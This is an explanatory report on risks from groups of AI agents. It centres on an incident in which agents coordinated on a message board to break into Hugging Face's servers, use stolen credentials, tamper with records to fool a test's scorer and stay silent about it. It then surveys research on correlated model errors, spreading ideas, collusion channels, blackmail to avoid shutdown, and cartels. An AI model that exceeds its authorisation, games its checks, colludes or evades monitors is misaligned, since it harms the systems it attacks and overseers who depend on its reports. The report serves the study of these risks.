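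Even a weak preference for helping can have large effects when one agent's loss benefits hundreds of others. A fleet can find volunteers for dangerous jobs even if no member is devoted to the others, as long as some believe their own prospects are hopeless.

### Why they joined an attack they knew was out of scope

Wijk and colleagues had a sample of the agents' records checked and found many agents acknowledging that they were doing something nobody intended, and none concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records contradict an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

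The table shows the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system sorted the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or computers that the group could share | 66 |
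| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Receiving an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

On average, each agent gave between three and four reasons, so the table doesn't show which were decisive. By a separate estimate, about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the scoring program, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but hoped to find something interesting and share it.

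A few agents refused to take part. One realised that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account to upload harmful data, judged this to be malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI found others that left the board, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." At least one posted its refusal on the board.

More often, ethical concerns changed what an agent did without making it stop. One agent obtained a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's running machines. It decided not to do either because the ethical risks were too great, but it kept using stolen credentials.

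Another agent considered sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It would have sent the email from a computer that the agents had broken into, so it asked the board to approve or veto the idea. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent was apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first weakness in the company's servers. It had been willing to help hundreds of agents break into a company, even though it objected to misleading one person.

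Agents also tampered with some records of their own actions, mostly in small tests and to deceive the scoring program rather than people.

No agent is known to have told a human what was happening. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered it. One thought it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials, and another noted that it had no user to notify. None looked for a way to report, and some warned other agents on the message board instead.

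This silence is a problem for the view that many systems keep one another in check, which relies on at least one of them reporting the others. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had independently had even a one in 400 chance of doing so, the chance that none did would have been only 5%. But copies of one model don't decide independently, and OpenAI had given these agents neither an obvious way to report nor a reward for doing so. The case shows that having more than a thousand agents able to report doesn't guarantee that one will, but it doesn't show what they would have done if reporting had been easy and rewarded.

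### Training, a common incentive and deference

No one explicitly told these agents to join forces, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In part of its training, agents could hand work to one another and exchange messages through a tool designed for this. OpenAI believes that the model carried this habit over to situations where it did not have permission to do so. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Agents also had access to the earlier message board during some of the training, so the model may have learned that such boards are useful.

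This could plausibly explain why the agents were so ready to talk and share. But nobody has published results from the same test on a similar model without multi-agent training. The small share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the attack doesn't show whether the explanation is right either, because that share depends partly on how many of them OpenAI launched.

The shared incentive is easier to demonstrate. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one the models had solved before. Agents that could make progress honestly had much less reason to seek out other agents.

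The agents' incentives were also unusually well aligned. A method for deceiving the scoring program would help every agent whose task was impossible, and one agent's success did not reduce another's. The agents therefore lacked a cartel member's incentive to cheat its partners. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades but no sign that agents tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

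A common incentive alone could explain why an agent uses the board, but not why the founder handed over its notes just before its run ended, or why an agent would spend time on a tool that helps only others. A trained habit of treating other agents as colleagues explains this behaviour better.

The agents stopped hesitating partly because they deferred to other agents. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no more right to approve the action than the first. The agents may have taken such messages for instructions because a model trained to work in teams normally receives its tasks from other agents.

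Deference can also spread restraint, as it did when one veto stopped the email to the dataset's owner. Whether it spreads restraint or cheating depends on which messages an agent sees first and how confident they sound. By the time of the attack, an agent new to the board found it full of messages from others that had already decided to cheat.

The way participation grew also suggests that the agents influenced one another. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed the first weakness in Hugging Face's servers, and the share then rose above 90%. This resembles the cascade that Christiano described, in which each system joins once others have made success look likely. But the agents rarely wrote about being caught or punished by people, so they probably joined because the attack had become the most promising project on the board, rather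 than because it had become safe to revolt.

The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence can't clearly distinguish between them. The incentive best explains the agents' goal, training best explains their readiness to work together, and deference best explains how quickly doubters went along. None of them implies that models will behave this way in every setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise computer systems while taking ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT.

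### How far the case extends

The agents were trying to pass a test. They sought credentials and control of computers because they thought these would help, and they lost interest when these didn't help. The board's main organiser, for example, was interested in Hugging Face's systems because they might be connected to the software it had to break into, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents reported no connection. This is far from the influence-seeking that Christiano feared, in which systems seek lasting power. But it shows that AI systems can commit a serious joint attack without a grand aim.

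Agents often found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board attracted those most likely to join. The figure of more than 90% therefore doesn't measure the share of AI agents in general that would join such an attack. An agent with an ordinary job, a solvable task and a user to answer to might behave differently.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model, so the case also provides little evidence about whether models from rival developers would join forces. It better supports the view that similar systems fail together. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did cooperate with the research model's agents, but both models came from OpenAI and worked on the same test.

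The case fits Drexler's theory in that almost all the conditions he listed as making collusion easier were present. The agents were alike and had compatible aims, and any of them could contact any other. They worked together for days and could see the results of each other's actions. The attack could also succeed without the agents that refused. The case is harder to reconcile with his expectation that developers can control these conditions. OpenAI had tried to control the most important one by keeping the agents apart, but they started communicating within a day.

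The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported another incident in August 2026 in which agents coordinated across separate runs. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said an incident involving the institute was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. These reports make it less likely that the July attack was peculiar to one research model, but they don't show how often agents could have cooperated and didn't.

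## How far different systems share faults and pass them on

Copies of one model carried out almost all of the July attack, so it doesn't show how a group of different models would behave. A firm can protect itself by buying from several developers if their models have different faults, but this helps little if the faults are mostly the same. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models from rival developers make many of the same mistakes, although some pairs share far fewer than others.

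### Three reasons why systems fail alike

If firms hand their bookkeeping to ten thousand instances of one AI model, those instances will all tend to misread the same kind of invoice because they have the same weights, the numbers that training produced. A rival's model has different weights, but it may misread the invoice too if both developers trained their models on the same accounting textbooks and rewarded the same kind of answer. Even two unrelated systems will record the wrong amount if the bank sends both the same corrupted statement.

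Moving half the firms to the rival's model protects them from faults specific to one set of weights. It protects them from faults caused by training only to the extent that the two developers trained their models differently. It doesn't protect them from the corrupted statement unless one of the models happens to detect the corruption.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results.

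| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Product names are a poor guide to which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers who compared them knew of no public statement linking the two.

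Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them. In the Helm collection, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while both models being one standard deviation above average in accuracy added about 13. In the HuggingFace collection, accuracy added only 5 points, slightly less than a shared company or a shared basic design. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even if they look different. The pattern could also arise without convergence, because better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

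Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much pairs of models share errors, after accounting for wrong answers that tempt models in general. They gave ten sets of test questions to 38 models, including GPT-5.6. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws the pair to the same wrong answer. A score of 0 means the pair shares no more errors than chance would produce, and 1 means that whenever one model errs, the other makes the same error.

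Two models were judged more similar the more space a compression program saved by storing their answers to open-ended questions together, after correcting for which characters the answers contained. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors beyond chance. The most different pairs scored about half that, 0.086, so they still shared some errors. Pairs whose answers were most similar in meaning scored almost the same as pairs whose answers were least similar in meaning. These scores may understate the errors a whole fleet has in common, because a wrong answer that attracts every model is counted partly as chance.

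Shared errors matter more when many organisations rely on AI for the same decision. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged applicants independently, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, but applying elsewhere would not have helped the others.

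There is less evidence about agents that carry out long tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) examined failures by agents working at a computer's command line. For every model, large or small, the most frequent failures included repeating steps, ignoring instructions and checking the result too little. The models therefore fail in similar ways, though not necessarily on the same tasks.

### Illustration 7: three forecasters that count as one

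*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Suppose n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of

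s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If their errors were independent, the variance would be s²/n. The group is therefore as accurate as a smaller number of independent forecasters, namely

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Forecasters consulted | Independent forecasters they are worth if r = 0.2 | The same if r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

Even a thousand such models would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones, because that number can never exceed 1/r. A firm that wants better forecasts gains more from finding one model with different errors than from adding hundreds that make the usual errors.

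Some of the correlation is unavoidable. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so even very good forecasters with no shared fault will make similar errors. But human forecasters face such surprises too, and their errors are much less correlated.

### Safety methods with the same weak points

Exam answers and forecasts are weak evidence about whether rival models would act together against people. That depends more on whether developers' alignment methods fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines this for seven techniques.

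Developers often hope that several imperfect safeguards will together give good protection. In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. As with faults in a fleet, a shared cause of failure removes this protection.

Dung and Mai listed seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
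- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude.
- Narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, as when training on insecure code led models to behave badly in unrelated areas.
- Checking a task is hardly easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

They then used published research and their own reasoning to judge which conditions threaten which techniques.

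| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | people rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | another AI rates the answers, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | a stronger AI learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | two AIs argue, and a human picks the winner | 5, with 1 unclear |
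| Representation engineering | developers alter patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | the AI explains and predicts but does not act | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | a person splits a task among weaker AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined result | 2 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same weak points. Human feedback shares all of them except collusion, because it involves no second AI to collude with. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three together is very risky. The three are cheap and fit the way developers already train models, so competing companies have good reason to choose them. This supports Hubinger's expectation that rivals' systems will be aligned to about the same degree.

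Some combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering, whose only clear shared weakness is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining the two, and on techniques that may be less reliable alone but fail under different conditions. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgements are debatable. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A shared condition shows that two techniques could fail together, but not how likely this is. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards that apply after training, which may have quite different weak points.

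Using AI to improve alignment techniques could spread faults further. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents trained on the same flawed human judgements will make systematic errors in their research that human reviewers are likely to miss. If a hundred such agents report that a new technique is safe, they may all have made the same mistake.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

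Systems that start out different can also acquire one another's faults. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered one way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a second model, the student, on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When someone later asks the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says it loves cats.

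Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. They also proved a result that helps explain why. If both start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data, even lists of numbers, also moves it towards the teacher in general. A model with different starting weights has no such link between numbers and cats.

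The effect is worrying because developers often train new models on text from older ones, and that text can pass on a harmful trait even after they delete every harmful sentence. But the effect depends on the models sharing a base model, so a company is mainly at risk from its own earlier models and their relatives. In this case, running models from different developers does protect against it.

The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. If this is right, developers could avoid the problem by training the whole model. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't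 easily check whether LoRA explains the effect in those models.

### Ideas that pass between agents

Agents can also influence one another through the messages they exchange, without any training. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an idea can spread by persuading each agent that adopts it to pass it on. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.

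In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers gave one agent instructions to promote an idea, such as love of whales, the dominance of one country or the supremacy of AI over humans. They had developed these instructions by having a language model vary them over many rounds and keeping the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

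Harmless ideas spread among all the models tested. In one run, agents that were supposed to write ordinary software began designing a program to translate the clicks of sperm whales, and planned to contact whale researchers. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Some Gemini agents that adopted the idea wrote programs to preserve it and talked about "purging" other agents that had not joined. They rarely did anything more serious, and they probed the cloud server they were running on in only one of 20 trials.

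The second experiment tested whether ideas survive a long chain of brief encounters. After each agent met another, it lost its memory of the conversation and kept only its files. Many ideas survived ten such encounters but changed. For instance, a message that agents' own existence depended on American technology became one about their dependence on the Linux software they ran on. The ideas that lasted best included an instruction to copy them word for word.

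Agents became almost completely immune when their instructions included a short warning about self-spreading ideas, and agents that already had a task were harder to infect than idle ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore consider the risk real but currently limited. Anderson suggests that these defences may have worked partly because it is hard to simulate ideas that would arise and spread among real agents. Agents adopted the practices that spread on the July message board to solve a problem they already had, which gave those practices an advantage over whale-loving slogans.

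A warning may not help if the message contains nothing to recognise. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent towards a concept by giving it text that had no apparent connection to it. The bias then spread through a network of six agents, weakening but not disappearing, in both network layouts they tried. Anderson thinks this kind of spread would be much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion. It is reassuring for now that the bias weakens as it spreads, since a bias that fades at every step can't take over a large fleet by this route alone.

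### Illustration 8: when immune agents stop an idea

Models differ in which ideas they adopt, so a mixed fleet can slow an idea down. Suppose each infected agent contacts c others, a share s of all agents is susceptible, and each susceptible agent has a probability p of adopting the idea. An infected agent then infects

c × p × s

others on average. The idea spreads as long as this number is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. To stop the idea, the immune share must therefore be above 1 − 1/(cp). The table assumes that p is 0.5.

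| Contacts per agent | New infections per agent if none are immune | Immune share needed to stop the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99.8% |

If each agent talks to only four others, an idea stops spreading when slightly more than half of the agents run a model that rejects it. On a message board with a thousand readers, this would make almost no difference. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of adopting the idea and passing it on. A warning given to every agent would have to cut that chance to below 0.1% to stop the spread. The number of agents that can read the same message may therefore matter more than the number of different models they run.

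### Many instances in the same situation

A fault can also strike many agents at once without passing between them. Anderson argues this about context-dependent misalignment, where a system behaves well in most situations but pursues the wrong goal in some. Although this sounds less dangerous than a secret goal that a system pursues everywhere, it can still affect many agents together because they often share a situation. For example, they may all work on one company's code or visit the same popular website, and something there may trigger the fault in all of them.

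Suppose a model misbehaves in one situation out of a thousand. If 30,000 agents running that model are all in different situations, about 30 misbehave at any time, and the others can catch them. If they all open the same file and it triggers the fault, all 30,000 misbehave together. The average rate may be the same in both cases, so a test that samples situations at random would not distinguish them.

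Models from different developers may react to the same situation in the same way. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from across the industry misbehaved in staged situations, including by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. It adds new cases of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These cases show that the problem isn't confined to one model. They can't show whether the situation or the similar training matters more, because the models have both in common.

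In its reports, Anthropic recognises the danger. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) found no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and limited context-dependent misalignment. Its August report treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three routes to catastrophe. Anthropic raised the estimated risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

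Anderson finds the August report thoughtful and its estimate of the present risk broadly reasonable. But he believes that Anthropic underestimates how widely such failures could occur at once in critical work, and he expects many of its arguments to stop holding as models improve and developers train more of them to work in groups. He argues that many instances could suddenly turn without any hidden goal, so evidence that a model has no consistent hidden goal can't rule this out. He imagines every agent working on an AI company's code attempting a takeover at the same time.

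Anderson accepts that such failures are less dangerous than a revolt by systems that wait for the right moment. A fault triggered by accident will often appear when people can respond, and developers can look for it by putting many instances in the same situation during testing. The July attack supports his main point, since the agents needed no lasting secret aim to go wrong together, but it is weaker evidence that a sudden takeover could happen.

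### What different models are good for

Using several different models is more useful for raising an alarm than for deciding an answer by vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On the questions they got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority's answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. One reason is that a simple vote counts the weakest models' answers as much as the best models'. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

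A firm could therefore have a person check every case in which any model disagrees. This catches many more errors than a vote but also produces more false alarms. If 15 models each raise a false alarm in 2% of cases, independently of one another, people must check about 26% of cases. Agents at Anthropic made over a billion decisions in August, so even one false alarm per thousand decisions would have left people with over a million cases to check that month.

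*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models can be a better guide to whether an answer is right than models trained specially to check each step of the reasoning. But on six problems, all four models in the panel agreed on an answer marked as wrong. In four of these, the models were actually wrong, each time because of a shared habit. For example, every model gave the energy of a reaction per mole, as is standard in chemistry, when the correct answer was per gram. Adding a fifth model with the same habit would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

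The same limits apply to AI monitors. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it tends to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. This supports Anderson's advice to use monitors from a different model family. Such a monitor is more likely to notice faults that come from the agent's weights, and it probably won't pick up traits that pass only between related models. It offers less protection against errors that most developers' training produces, and may offer none if the same file or message misleads both the agent and its monitor. For those cases, a firm needs checks that don't depend on the same information, such as counting the stock or asking the bank for a fresh statement.

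## Whether a group does more, or worse, than its members would alone

If what a group does is just the sum of what its members would do alone, testing agents one at a time is nearly enough. A hundred agents get more done than one even if they never interact, so to find out whether interacting makes agents more capable, researchers have to compare a group with separate agents that do the same amount of work. To find out whether it makes them behave worse, researchers have to give the same job to a group and to a single agent running the same model.

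### Finding flaws in software

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes the first comparison for vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a virtual computer each and a shared forum, and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

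With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the lone agents found 21 vulnerabilities and the group found 266. The group produced 27 million tokens, the fragments of text in which a model writes, while the lone agents produced 6.5 million. The group therefore found about ten vulnerabilities per million tokens, compared with three for the lone agents. However, the lone agents had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token.

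The group's main advantage was therefore that it could choose where to search. Its members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may explain why the two methods had only 12 finds in common. Anthropic expects this sort of specialisation to outperform separate searching in future, but its experiment doesn't yet show that.

Wijk and colleagues think the July message board helped the agents reach several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, the agents built versions of many target programs that, unlike the originals, could be broken into in the required way. They also developed a tool that made the record show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the agents studied used it.

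The agents never got the test to use their altered programs, and by 13 July they had found no general way to fool the scoring program. Much of their coordination was aimed at a check that didn't exist, and Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### What contact can add

A group can split a job and work on all the parts at once. This matters most when time is short, because an attacker with many agents can do more before the defenders respond. Members can specialise, and when one discovers something, the others don't have to repeat the work. If a group loses members, as the July agents did when they ran experiments that ended their own runs, the rest can continue from the notes those members left.

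Anderson suggests that these advantages matter more in real attacks than in Anthropic's search. An agent that reads the right piece of code can find a flaw without help, but a real attack often combines several discoveries, and current models rarely connect distant fields unless someone prompts them. In a group, an agent that has found one weakness can tell another what to look for next.

### Illustration 9: a break-in that takes several discoveries

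Suppose a break-in requires k separate discoveries, such as a password, a flaw in a server and a way to run commands on it. Each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of making any one of these discoveries in the time available. If the agents work alone, one of them has to make all k discoveries itself. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1ᵏ)¹⁰⁰.

If they share what they find, it is enough for somebody to make each discovery, and the chance of success is

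(1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰)ᵏ.

| Discoveries needed | Chance of success if agents work alone | Chance if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The results of Anthropic's search and the attack on Hugging Face can both be right. Sharing makes no difference when one discovery is enough, which is close to the situation in the search. The attack was more like the lower rows of the table, since one agent found the first weakness and another turned the group's access into control of the servers.

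The calculation is generous to groups, because it assumes that every agent notices, understands and believes what the others have found.

### When contact gets in the way

In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents often failed to use information that only some members had. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but some agents also had private facts that should have shown that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of cases, but groups running other Claude models were right in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

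Making agents more trusting would not solve this, because an agent has to take a lone colleague seriously when it is right but ignore it when it is lying. In a related test, an agent relied on four informants, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

Agents in larger groups also got in each other's way. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to write a fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were bad, whether or not one agent acted as chief executive. The 80-agent groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared program, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by leaving each other's files alone. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively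 and still completed most of its changes.

Copies of a model also tend to do the same thing at the same moment. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first branch of the program the same name. That was harmless, but in another experiment agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity, and each tried to get ahead by sending up to 30 requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. One agent sending requests that often might have caused no trouble.

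### Less ethical than the same model alone

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how single agents and organisations of agents running the same model behave on 12 tasks. In each task, behaving badly could bring better business results.

In ten of the tasks, which the researchers based on cases brought by American federal agencies, the agents worked as consultants. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal through lending that led to a 355-million-dollar settlement over discrimination. In the organisations, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a joint proposal. The single agent had to imagine a similar discussion before writing its own. Another AI model then scored the proposals against principles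 that Anthropic publishes for Claude.

The other two tasks were to write software, and the researchers could score the results by counting. A news recommender could get more views by promoting false stories, and a hospital system could save money by leaving patients with sepsis untreated.

Organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in two of the settings.

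| Setting | How far organisations scored below single agents on ethics, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, so the consultancy gap for Opus 4.1 was very large. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. But more than three-quarters of it remained when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from groups, also scored organisations lower, giving them an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

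Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how the organisations divided the work. A single consultant had to consider the whole proposal and always thought about the ethics. In an organisation, an agent that only searched the web or projected revenue usually didn't. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

In one software run, an agent devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the plan without mentioning that the two methods conflicted. Such a reviewer may do harm if its presence makes the other agents less careful.

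Anderson points out that contact might make each agent worse, or that a group might behave worse even though its members stay the same. The consultancy results fit the second explanation better. A web-search agent can do its small job properly and still contribute to a harmful plan, so the failure lies largely in how the agents interact. The results also count against the hope that members of a group will restrain one another, because some agents objected but the group could proceed without their consent.

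It is less clear how widely this applies. The researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics, and many groups face no such conflict. They found similarly large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored poorly on ethics even alone. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that the benefits of better single-agent training can carry over to groups, but the news task shows that developers can't rely on this.

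### Secret channels and fraud

Agents can also divide into factions within a group. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test of this on a simulated social network, where malicious agents try to defraud ordinary ones through posts, private messages and simulated payments. Each malicious agent can see what the other malicious agents are doing and decide whether to work with them.

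The test can show how well agents cooperate on a crime. The researchers gave the malicious agents their goal, so the results don't show whether honest agents would turn to crime together. Shanghai AI Lab reports that safety scores for collusion were gradually worsening in newer models. It didn't assign collusion to its green, yellow or red risk zones, because the danger depends on the surrounding system as well as the model.

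Nakamura and colleagues tested this more directly with COLOSSEUM, in which teams of agents divide up tasks and are supposed to seek the best result for the whole team. The researchers gave two members of some teams a secret channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one. They measured how close each agent came to the best result it could have got for itself, and checked whether the pair with the secret channel came closer than their teammates. An AI judge also rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

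| Instructions to the pair | Models in which the pair gained an advantage | Models in which the judge's rating rose by 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the team | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Work for the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The result for pairs that were supposed to work for the team could easily be due to chance. If the channel had no effect and each model's result was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time, while 15 or more would rise only about 1% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can collude when asked than that they collude unasked.

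Some messages from the first kind of pair were quite innocent. In one, an agent claimed a job that suited its skills and suggested that the two avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra communication channel.

A faction's power also depended on its members. In a simulated hospital system, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their goals, while pairs from ordinary departments often failed. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by watching such agents more closely. Reading the secret channel reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims against shared records.

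### Agents with conflicting orders

Agents can also harm people by fighting one another. Anthropic tested this after noticing similar behaviour in real use. It told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one program running on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours at a time.

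All the models soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down a rival's work. Some disguised their own code to protect it. One agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave it alone.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out, or didn't end within the four hours. 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But the more capable models weren't consistently gentler. Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and their skill let them use force sooner.

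These three agents were copies of one model, as nearly all the July attackers were. The attackers cooperated because the same trick would have helped all of them, whereas only one of the three agents could succeed. Whether copies cooperate may therefore depend more on their tasks than on how similar they are, which supports the earlier objection that even identical systems can conflict if their goals differ.

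### Cartels and broken truces

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as it can. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. According to a summary that Anderson cites, Claude also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds during the test.

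Anthropic traced this behaviour to training for business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind, but it found that the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had.

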